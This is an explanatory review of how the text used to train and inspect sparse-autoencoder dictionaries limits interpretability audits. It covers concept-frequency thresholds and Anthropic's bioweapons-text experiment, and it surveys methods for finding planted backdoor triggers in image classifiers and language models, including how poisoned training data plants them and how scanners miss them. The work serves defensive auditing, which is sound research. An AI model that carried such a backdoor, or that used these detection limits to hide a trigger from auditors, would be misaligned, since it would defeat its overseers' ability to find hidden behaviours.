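# Choosing activation datasets for interpretability audits when the dangerous inputs are unknown

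## How text shapes a feature dictionary

An interpretability audit examines a language model's internal numbers as well as its answers, to look for flaws that ordinary testing may miss, such as a hidden goal or a harmful behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. Many of these audits depend on a dictionary, which is a long list of recurring patterns in those numbers. To build one, researchers feed the model a large collection of documents, record what it computes, and train a small neural network to learn patterns from the recordings. The dictionary leaves out patterns that never occur when the model processes those documents, and often leaves out rare ones too.

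Ordinary web text contains little dangerous material. Adding chatbot conversations, deliberately hostile prompts or documents about weapons can fill some of the gaps, but someone has to choose what to add. Red-teamers, who search for bad behaviour by writing prompts meant to bring it out, face much the same choice. How much an auditor needs to know beforehand depends on how a dictionary learns from its text.

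### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an activation in the main pathway between layers has 2,304 numbers.

Single numbers in the vector are hard to interpret because one number may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore hypothesize that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which they call a feature. A model can represent far more features than the space has dimensions if only a few are active on any one token. This is called superposition. To separate the features, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, sampled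 a model's activations, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them, and then worked out what each learned unit responded to. Most later work follows the same steps.

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of strengths $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each unit that fired:

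$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset. The units are called latents, and together they make up the dictionary. Some authors call them features, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because researchers have to establish whether a learned unit matches something the model uses.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower a loss. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the loss is

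$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

with the text distribution $D$ written out explicitly. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents that fire, so that training favours explanations with few active parts. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

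The symbol in front of the bracket, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$, matters most for an auditor. It means an average over activations from the chosen text, so an error on a token counts in proportion to how often similar tokens appear in that text, regardless of how dangerous the token is. Other designs share this property. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the $k$ strongest latents on each token. They scaled the method to 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, but their loss is still an average over text.

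### Why rare concepts go missing

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a simplified model shows where they go. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, assume that each latent serves a single feature and that features do not overlap. If feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and the dictionary spends $n_i$ latents on it, the expected loss is

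$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on a token where feature $i$ is active. Take the simplest kind of feature, one that is either on or off. Without a latent it costs 1 whenever it appears, because the dictionary fails to rebuild it. With one latent the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity cost $\lambda$ remains. The latent therefore lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$.

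With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a latent for a concept that appears once in a thousand tokens lowers the loss by 0.0009. A latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens lowers it one-millionth as much. So the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most frequent features and leave out the rest, however interesting.

Real features overlap, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, and some may not be simple on-off switches. A feature can also be a curved surface with several dimensions, and a dictionary may keep lowering its loss by using more latents to cover a common surface in smaller pieces. In one of their simulations, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because the remaining latents went to a single common feature. They could not settle whether real dictionaries behave this way. For some of their toy surfaces, adding latents stopped reducing the loss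 after the first few. If real dictionaries do behave this way, rare concepts are less likely to get a latent than the simple ranking suggests.

Rarity also slows learning, even when the dictionary has spare capacity. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that under ordinary gradient descent, the training signal for an isolated feature is proportional to its frequency, so the same error in a latent's direction gets a smaller correction when the feature is rarer. Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to cancel this effect. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than every dictionary they compared it with. In a test on Gemma-2-2B of how well single latents pick out concepts, it matched a public dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens after training on about 6 million.

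A better training rule can extract more from a few examples, which weakens the case for adding special text. But no training rule can recover a feature's direction from text that never activates the feature, because there is no signal to rescale.

A feature dictionary depends on which features occur together in the text, as well as how often each one occurs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training activations. An auditor who adds a thousand documents in which a dangerous topic always appears in the same format may get one latent that combines the topic and the format.

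The same problem occurs with images. In a test on bird photographs, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that one concept, purple underparts, was missing because very few birds in the collection had them.

### Concept frequency in the Claude 3 Sonnet study

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. To find out which concepts had their own latent, they gave the model a short phrase for each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each latent from examples of text. A human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

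Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out what determined whether a concept had a latent, the researchers took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They compared whether each concept had a latent with how often it appeared in a proxy for the dictionaries' training text. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The threshold frequency, at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent, was similar in all four groups and fell as the dictionaries grew. In each dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" latents, those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million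 tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, so its threshold was near one in 12 million.

By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion alive latents. The researchers add that if a latent needs a fixed number of examples to form, the training text must also grow in proportion to the dictionary.

The rule is rough. It is based on everyday nouns, which can be counted by searching for a single word, but a concept like "concealing a motive" can't be counted that way. A missing latent also does not prove that the information is missing, since several latents can specify a concept jointly. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for New York State would together identify New York City. The test also relies on written explanations, so a vague explanation could cause it to miss a latent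 that exists.

A more serious difficulty is that Templeton and colleagues could not tell why a rare element lacked a latent. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled the text on which Anthropic had trained Claude 3 Sonnet. The element may have appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text, or too rarely in the model's for the model to form a distinct feature. Adding text to the dictionary's training data can help only in the first case, and the experiment with added bioweapons text has some bearing on this point.

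Building bigger dictionaries is the obvious alternative to guessing which text to include, but it appears to require a lot of compute. Anthropic researcher Chris Olah observed in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections within them. Assuming a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he inferred that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had resolved. Most features could be very rare, and finding them may be "effectively impossible" without much more efficient methods. Bigger dictionaries may not fix reconstruction errors either. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that they mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones.

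### Where an auditor chooses text

The text used to train a dictionary determines its coverage, the share of the model's features that it represents. The composition of that text matters separately from its size. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, streamed the same web text through a model and selected equal numbers of activations in two ways. Random selection preserved the frequencies of the original text. The second method favoured activations far from those already selected, which shifted training towards unusual points. The random sample gave better reconstruction, but the more spread-out sample gave latents with better automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons.

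The amount of text also affected the dictionary. With 5 million tokens of training text, 2% of latents closely matched those in a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, and with 50 million tokens, 29% did. However, even a second run on the same text with a different random seed gives a somewhat different dictionary.

Once the dictionary exists, someone has to work out what its millions of latents mean. The usual method is to run text through the model, collect the passages that activate each latent most strongly, and have a language model write a label based on them. This is the first use of inspection text, and the label can only reflect what that text contains.

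*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that studying a neuron on one dataset can give a misleading picture of what it represents. The paper predates the common use of sparse autoencoders and examines single neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. On novels, it seemed to respond to something else. Across four collections of text, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, each of which looked convincing to a person who saw only one collection.

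Dictionary latents can still miss a meaning when the language or script changes. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied latents from public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, using labels from a public directory. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on the same sentence in Serbian. The latents missed the meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, though this figure is an upper bound because Karne selected them for firing on English and Russian. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic script as in Latin script, although the two versions were letter-for-letter equivalents. The labels did not indicate the gap between languages, so an auditor who trusts a label such as "deception" may be relying on a detector that works mainly in English.

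In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, the labelling examples came from two public research collections, which contained none of the formatted human-assistant conversations Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model. One latent fired reliably on such conversations, and from the public examples it appeared to represent dialogue and the notion of assistants. Those examples could not show its role in the model's own behavior as an assistant, so the researchers had to test that by forcing the latent to a negative value, which made the model stop responding in the manner of an assistant.

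The second use of inspection text is during the audit itself, when auditors run inputs through the model and see which latents fire. Nobody can read through 34 million latents, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with targeted prompts. They wrote a sentence about a concept and looked at the latents that fired most strongly. Often they used several prompts together, kept the latents that fired on all of them, and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. Sometimes they had Claude generate the prompts, such as examples of "AIs pretending to be good". Somebody must already have thought to look for pretence before running a search like that. A latent may be in the dictionary, correctly labelled, and still go unnoticed because no prompt activates it.

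These choices are less binding because latents generalise. Anthropic trained its dictionaries on text alone, with no images or formatted conversations, yet many latents responded sensibly to both. A latent for backdoors in computer code also fired on pictures of hidden cameras. So the training text needs to contain inputs that activate the same feature as the inputs that would reveal a flaw, but it doesn't need to contain those inputs themselves.

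*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers avoiding the choice of dataset by using text that includes every concept of interest. For a language model, that could mean its whole original training set, which would take too much computation to be practical. Even with unlimited computation, rare concepts would remain just as rare relative to everything else, and a behaviour added by later fine-tuning might have no counterpart in the original text.

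### What one per cent of the text can do

Suppose that a concept occurs once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, and that an auditor gives a share $s$ of the dictionary training text to one chosen domain. If the concept's frequency is $p$ in ordinary text and $q$ in the domain, its frequency in the mixture is

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

With $s$ at 1%, the result depends almost entirely on $q$:

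| Domain that receives 1% of the text | Concept's frequency in that domain | Frequency in the mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely matched | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000-fold rise |
| Related but broad | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 91 million | about 11-fold rise |
| Unrelated | never | about 1 in 1.01 billion | 1% fall |

In a training run of 40 billion tokens, the length Gao and colleagues used, the concept would appear about 40 times in ordinary text. The closely matched domain raises that to about 400,000, the broad domain raises it to about 440, and the unrelated domain leaves it slightly under 40.

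The frequency threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is about one in 12 million. The closely matched domain takes the concept from about 80 times too rare to more than 100 times as common as it needs to be. Less than a hundredth of one per cent of the text would have been enough. The broad domain helps but leaves the concept seven or eight times too rare. These comparisons apply a rule derived from nouns to a concept of any kind, so they indicate only scale.

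A wrong guess does more harm than the 1% fall in the bottom row suggests. Mixing in text from an unrelated domain also makes that domain's specialised concepts more frequent. The allocation rule of Michaud and colleagues implies that a dictionary of fixed size will give latents to the concepts that become common enough, leaving fewer for those near the bottom of the ranking, where a rare danger would be.

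Dividing the formula by $p$ gives the gain:

$$\frac{p'}{p} = 1 - s + s\,\frac{q}{p}$$

The auditor controls $s$, the share of text drawn from a chosen domain, while ordinary text fixes $p$, the concept's frequency elsewhere. For a given $s$, the benefit depends on $q/p$, where $q$ is the concept's frequency in the chosen domain. If the domain supplies 1% of the text, doubling the concept's overall frequency requires a domain where it is 101 times as common as in ordinary text. But at the start of an audit, the auditor does not know which concept matters. To choose a domain where $q$ is high, the auditor must already have a correct belief about where the model's flaw lies, which is what the audit is meant to find out.

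An auditor who cannot name the right domain can still hedge across a fairly short list of domains that includes it. If the auditor divides the same 1% equally among a hundred domains, only one of them the closely matched domain from the table, the concept's frequency still rises about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10 million, which is just above the Claude 3 Sonnet threshold. With ten thousand domains, the frequency only doubles.

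### Domain, concept and trigger

The damage from this circularity depends on how specific the auditor's guess must be. For example, a medical chatbot might recommend one manufacturer's drugs whenever a user mentions a certain clinic. An auditor could guess the domain (medical advice), the more specific concept (covert promotion of a manufacturer), or the exact trigger, which is the input pattern that sets off the behaviour (the clinic's name).

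Guessing the domain of a flaw can be enough to get a latent for it into the dictionary. Medical text contains a fair amount of drug promotion, so giving it a larger share of the training text would make that feature more frequent, even if no one had thought of promotion as the flaw. Prompts about a domain can also reveal unexpected latents during inspection. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet innocuous questions about itself and removed latents that also fired on a question about the weather. They were left with latents for robots, ghosts, entrapment and consciousness, which the questions had not named.

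An auditor who can guess the concept has a much easier search, because they can look for it in the labels or write prompts about it. But finding a latent for the concept does not show that the model acts on it. Every large model has features for fraud and deceit because its training text includes material on both, and Templeton and colleagues warn against treating the existence of such a latent as evidence of danger. In the example, a latent for drug promotion would fire on any advertisement. Its firing is suspicious when the chatbot is giving advice that ought to be neutral. If that happens only when the clinic's name is in the prompt, an auditor who doesn't know the name may never see it.

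For some triggers, a rough guess at the domain or concept is not enough. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, and some feature becomes active only when that string is present, then $q$ is zero in every natural domain and in any mixture of them. The auditor would have to include the string itself, but an auditor who knows the string can type it into the chatbot and read the reply without using a dictionary. A dictionary is most useful when a rough idea of the domain or the concept is enough to find a latent, but a red-teamer would need the exact trigger to see the behaviour.

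## Finding planted triggers in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used image classifiers to give an early, clear account of the problem of choosing inputs in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. A tool that analyses a model on a dataset can only show how the model handles features in that dataset. If a classifier goes wrong whenever a picture contains a fork, no such tool will reveal this from pictures without forks. Someone who has pictures with forks can check the classifier's answers on them, which may work as well as the tool or better.

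For feature dictionaries, the objection applies mainly to inspection text, since latents can fire on inputs quite unlike their training text.

### Twelve planted triggers

To compare tools on known flaws, Casper and colleagues planted 12 flaws in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each flaw, called a trojan or backdoor, ties a trigger to a randomly chosen, unrelated class. They altered a small number of training pictures and fine-tuned the network for two passes over the whole training set. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

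Four of the triggers are patches, small images pasted somewhere in the picture. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network classify the picture as "bullfrog". Another four are styles, which change the look of the whole picture. Repainting a picture in the texture of elephant skin makes the network label it "ice cream". For each patch or style, the researchers altered about 1 in 3,000 training pictures. The last four are everyday objects that some of the pictures already contained, such as a fork, which the network learned to associate with the label "cicada". For each of these, the researchers changed only the labels, on about 1 in 1,500 pictures.

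The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures, and the everyday-object triggers on 31% to 43%. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one class of picture. For example, a green star makes the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan but is meant to have no effect on other pictures.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which map how much each part of a picture contributed to a network's answer. The task was easy because the pictures they supplied already contained a patch trigger, and they measured how well each map matched the patch's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in a picture without using the network. Most of the tools struggled to beat it, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the answer changes, did so consistently. Most of these tools would therefore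 have given little help even to an auditor who already had the right data.

### Building inputs instead of collecting them

Feature synthesis does without examples of the trigger. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it, step by step, to make the network more confident in a chosen class $t$. For a patch $\delta$, the search looks roughly like this:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log p_t(x \oplus \delta)\big] - \lambda R(\delta)$$

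Here $x \oplus \delta$ is a picture $x$ with the patch pasted in at a random place, $p_t$ is the probability the network assigns to class $t$, and $R$ is a penalty on noisy, unnatural patches. The formula still averages over a dataset, but ordinary pictures are enough because the optimisation supplies the trigger.

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods, which differ mainly in the kinds of images they can produce. TABOR looks for small trigger patterns. Four versions of feature visualisation create an image that activates either the output neuron for the class or internal neurons. They build it either from waves (Fourier) or with a small pattern-drawing network (CPPN). Adversarial patches optimise the pixels directly, while robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) adjust the internal activations of an image generator so that the patches look more like real objects.

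The researchers added two methods of their own. RFLA-Gen fine-tunes the generator to produce many patches. SNAFUE makes synthetic patches, then searches a pool of about 265,000 natural images for ones that affect the network similarly. This reintroduces the need for a dataset, but the images don't need labels.

For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The table shows the percentage who chose correctly, averaged over the four triggers of each kind. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

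| Method | Patches | Styles | Everyday objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
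| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen (new) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The 49% figure is for the combined set of images. The best single method, RFLA, reached 47%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Later descriptions are less clear about this. For example, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) attributes the 49% to the "best method".

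Nearly every method failed on style triggers. People who saw all nine sets of images did worse than chance, so the images probably led them to wrong options. Part of the reason may be that several of the methods produce only small patches, while a style covers the whole picture.

### What the search needs to know

Synthesis methods don't need pictures of the trigger, but in this benchmark the researchers gave every method the target class. Even the versions that visualised inner neurons selected those neurons by how much they raised the target class's score. For triggers that work on only one class of picture, most of the methods also optimised on pictures of that class. The human judges chose from eight options, one of which was correct.

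An auditor who doesn't know the target class could run the search once for each of the classifier's 1,000 classes. Triggers that also depend on the source class are harder to find, because there are nearly a million pairs of classes to try. The computation may be feasible, but the auditor then has to tell planted flaws from ordinary ones. In a separate experiment on a smaller network, Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For all but one pair, they found a natural image that fooled the network at least once. An auditor who searches every class will therefore have a very long list of flaws to sort through, many of them ordinary weaknesses, such as a picture of a cat that makes the network misclassify an envelope as a carton.

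One of the 2024 competition's two challenges had no multiple-choice options. The organisers had planted four more everyday objects in the network as triggers. They kept the objects secret but disclosed their target classes (lawn mower, drum, coho salmon and punching bag). The rules on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page allowed each entrant one guess per trigger, using any method. The answers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, two had all four right, two had three right, and one had only the spoon right.

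One of the wrong guesses for the punching bag was "boxing gloves", which a classifier with no planted trigger might also associate with punching bags. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, whose entry found three triggers, reported that a class's ordinary features tended to obscure the planted one.

Both of the entries that found all four triggers compared the network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, starts from a list of words, estimates how sensitive each network's score for a class is to each word's concept, and ranks the words by the difference between the two networks. It needs no pictures of the concepts, but the list has to include the trigger or something close to it. Nicolson asked a language model for words similar to the names of the ImageNet classes. Jieun Yun and colleagues improved on RFLA-Gen, partly by looking at how the planted flaws changed which classes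 the network confused. Five entries are too few to show that using a clean network explains these results, but the comparison does offer a way to discount ordinary features.

The other challenge kept the multiple-choice questions. Yun's team set a new record there on the original 12 triggers, although style triggers were still hard to identify. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, so real flaws may be much harder to find.

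### Reconstructing triggers in language models

*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes an attempt to extend auditing methods from image classifiers to language models. One team trained pairs of models in which one model had a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to identify that model. Given hints, the second team identified the harmful image classifier every time by using attacks on the inputs. Few of the methods worked on language models, where effective audits needed a hint about the kind of data that brought out the behaviour.

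Triggers are harder to find in language models than in image classifiers. Tokens are discrete, so a search can't adjust them gradually as it can pixels. The number of possible responses also grows exponentially with their length, so a search can't try each one in turn as it can a classifier's labels. Scanning methods therefore have to assume something about the response, the trigger or how the backdoor was planted.

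*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) assumes that the auditor has a small set of clean prompts for every response a backdoor might target. The method also has to exclude words that naturally lead to the response, such as "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text positive but is not a backdoor. The choice of possible triggers matters too. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that an older method, PICCOLO, could not be tested on the trigger "mb" because "mb" was not among the tokens PICCOLO searches.

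*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains, BAIT assumes that a backdoored model will complete its planted response from the first token alone, without the trigger. The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. Auditors therefore don't need to guess the response, provided it is a fixed string. When *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested BAIT, other strings often scored higher than the planted one. A language model judge was then needed to pick out the suspicious text, so the result also depends on the judge's criteria for what is suspicious.

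Qin, Hua and colleagues took the opposite case in 2025, in which the auditor knows the bad response and wants the circumstances that produce it. They limited themselves to triggers with a meaning, such as "the prompt is about fruit", and used a public feature dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their simplest method runs harmless prompts through the model and computes the gradient $g(x)$ of the loss on the known response, which shows how changes to the activations would make the response more or less likely. It then scores each latent by its direction $d_i$:

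$$a_i = d_i \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} g(x)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts. The top latents are candidates for the trigger. On a model that refused to discuss fruit, the top two concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". A related method, which optimises a sparse combination of latents to produce the response, succeeded in a blind audit. Hua planted a trigger and told Qin only the response, which complained about pseudoscience. Qin narrowed the trigger down to astrology combined with the language of divination.

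These planted responses all contained hints about their triggers, and the methods failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they found latents for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. They also tested an ordinary fact on a model with no backdoor. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the gradient method ranked a latent related to Mars in its top ten at only one of three layers. This approach doesn't require text containing the trigger, but it requires the response and a dictionary with a suitable latent, and even then it may not find the link.

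Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs less starting input. It gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and tests them on generic questions, looking for strings that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output less varied, and change the model's usual answers. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

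The search doesn't assume a particular trigger or response, but the final decision needs a test for bad behaviour. The researchers used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code. If the bad behaviour were of a different kind, an auditor could have the right trigger on the shortlist but no test that would flag it. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and it mainly handles fixed triggers.

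However, an auditor may not need the exact trigger string. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports harmful responses to alternative trigger words that the attacker never used. This makes an arbitrary trigger somewhat easier to find, although Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

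Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model, and their method does not rely on it. They fine-tune a public model they assume is clean to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy should not learn the hidden behaviour. They then run new prompts through both models and look for disagreement.

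One of their suspect models quotes Voldemort when a prompt effusively praises Harry Potter. The average disagreement was about 204 standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts when the prompt contained the trigger, and 3.7 above it for near misses, prompts that almost match the trigger. For another model, which answers racist prompts with sexist remarks, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5, so a near miss would hardly have stood out.

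The new prompts are the inspection text, and the comparison can flag a trigger only if some of them are close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 5,180 prompts for every suspect model. They had Claude write them for broad coverage without mentioning backdoors. But they also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain some like these.

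## Adding bioweapons text to a Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary

In September 2024, Anthropic published a short note on an experiment in which its researchers changed the text a dictionary learns from. They already knew they were interested in biological weapons. They looked for latents specific to these weapons in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and found few, even in the largest, which has 34 million latents. The closest matches concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

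The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the dictionary's training mix, and narrower latents appeared. One responded to discussion of modifying pathogens, and it was now the most useful latent for predicting whether a biology prompt was harmful. Another important latent responded to the spread of viral particles.

The evidence is thin because the researchers described two of the new latents but did not say how many there were, how large the new dictionary was, or how much of its training text concerned bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

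Still, the experiment bears on a question that Templeton and colleagues left open, whether a missing latent reflects a gap in the dictionary's training text or in Sonnet itself. The experiment changed only the dictionary's training text, not Sonnet, so Sonnet's activations must already have carried the finer distinctions. That does not prove that Sonnet uses them. The extra biology text may have led the dictionary to split one common feature into smaller pieces, as in the simulations by Michaud and colleagues.

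The original dictionary may also have had spare latents. About 65% of its latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these could have represented very rare concepts, since a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of that size. But if most of them were unused, the dictionary had enough latents and too few examples.

A broad latent for bioweapons doesn't seem to require a huge dictionary. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that fire more often on safety-related prompts than on ordinary instructions. They used a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B with about 131,000 latents, while Sonnet's largest has about 250 times as many. One of the highest-scoring examples they list is labeled "Biological weapons and related events". The comparison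 is loose because the label comes from a public directory and the model is different, but it suggests that Anthropic's added text mainly gave the dictionary more detail within the subject.

The Anthropic researchers proposed oversampling "safety-relevant behaviors" as a possible answer to what they call the "feature coverage" problem, so that the dictionary would focus on those behaviors instead of covering everything. Bioweapons, however, are a topic, and a language model can easily write text about a topic. Oversampling a behavior such as concealing a motive requires text that activates the feature the audited model uses when it conceals one. Stories about secretive people may or may not do that.

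### Classifying prompts with latents

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, tested whether latents help to separate harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence, on synthetic prompts. In the main version based on latents, the estimated probability that a prompt is harmful is

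$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_i w_i \max_t f_i(x_t)\Big)$$

where $f_i(x_t)$ is the strength of latent $i$ on token $t$, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Each latent counts at its strongest point in the prompt. A positive weight $w_i$ makes it evidence of harm, and a negative weight makes it evidence of harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers directly on the raw activations, without a dictionary.

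The test sets included several collections of synthetic prompts and one of human-written prompts. Oversampling biology text in the dictionary's training data improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the human-written one.

That exception matters because people write many of the prompts that a deployed classifier has to classify. The extra dictionary text was also synthetic, so part of the gain on the other sets may come from a style shared by machine-written biology prompts. Bricken and colleagues suspected that taking the maximum over the whole prompt may similarly let the classifier overfit to synthetic text, because it provides about a hundred times as many active latents. Using only the last token worked better on the human-written prompts.

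The researchers also tried a 1-million-latent Sonnet dictionary, again with extra biology text. Its latents did best on the synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on the human-written ones.

Latents outperformed raw activations by a wider margin after the researchers translated the synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted them into encodings such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. With a dictionary trained on a mix of 90% biology text, the latent-based classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

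The comparison is between having a dictionary and having none, so it doesn't show whether the biology text produced this result. To isolate the effect of oversampling, one would need a second dictionary of the same size, trained on ordinary text and tested on the same translated prompts.

A 90% share would also make the dictionary worse at nearly everything outside biology. Any concept that never occurs in biology text becomes ten times rarer in the mix, so by the frequency rule for Sonnet's dictionaries, it would need to be ten times as common in ordinary text to get a latent. That may be acceptable in a filter for biology prompts, but it is a problem in an audit for unknown flaws, which could lie outside biology.

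Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tried a similar method at OpenAI. They trained a dictionary for a version of ChatGPT-4o on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat, none of it chosen for the topics they wanted to classify. Classifiers using the dictionary's latents still detected harassment and violence better than those using raw activations. But when they trained the classifiers on English passages and tested them on other languages, the ones using latents generalized less well than the ones using raw activations, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The models and tasks also differ, so the missing topic text may not be the reason.

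In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) saw individual latents fail on translated text, as Karne did. The AUC of one latent that detected the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French.

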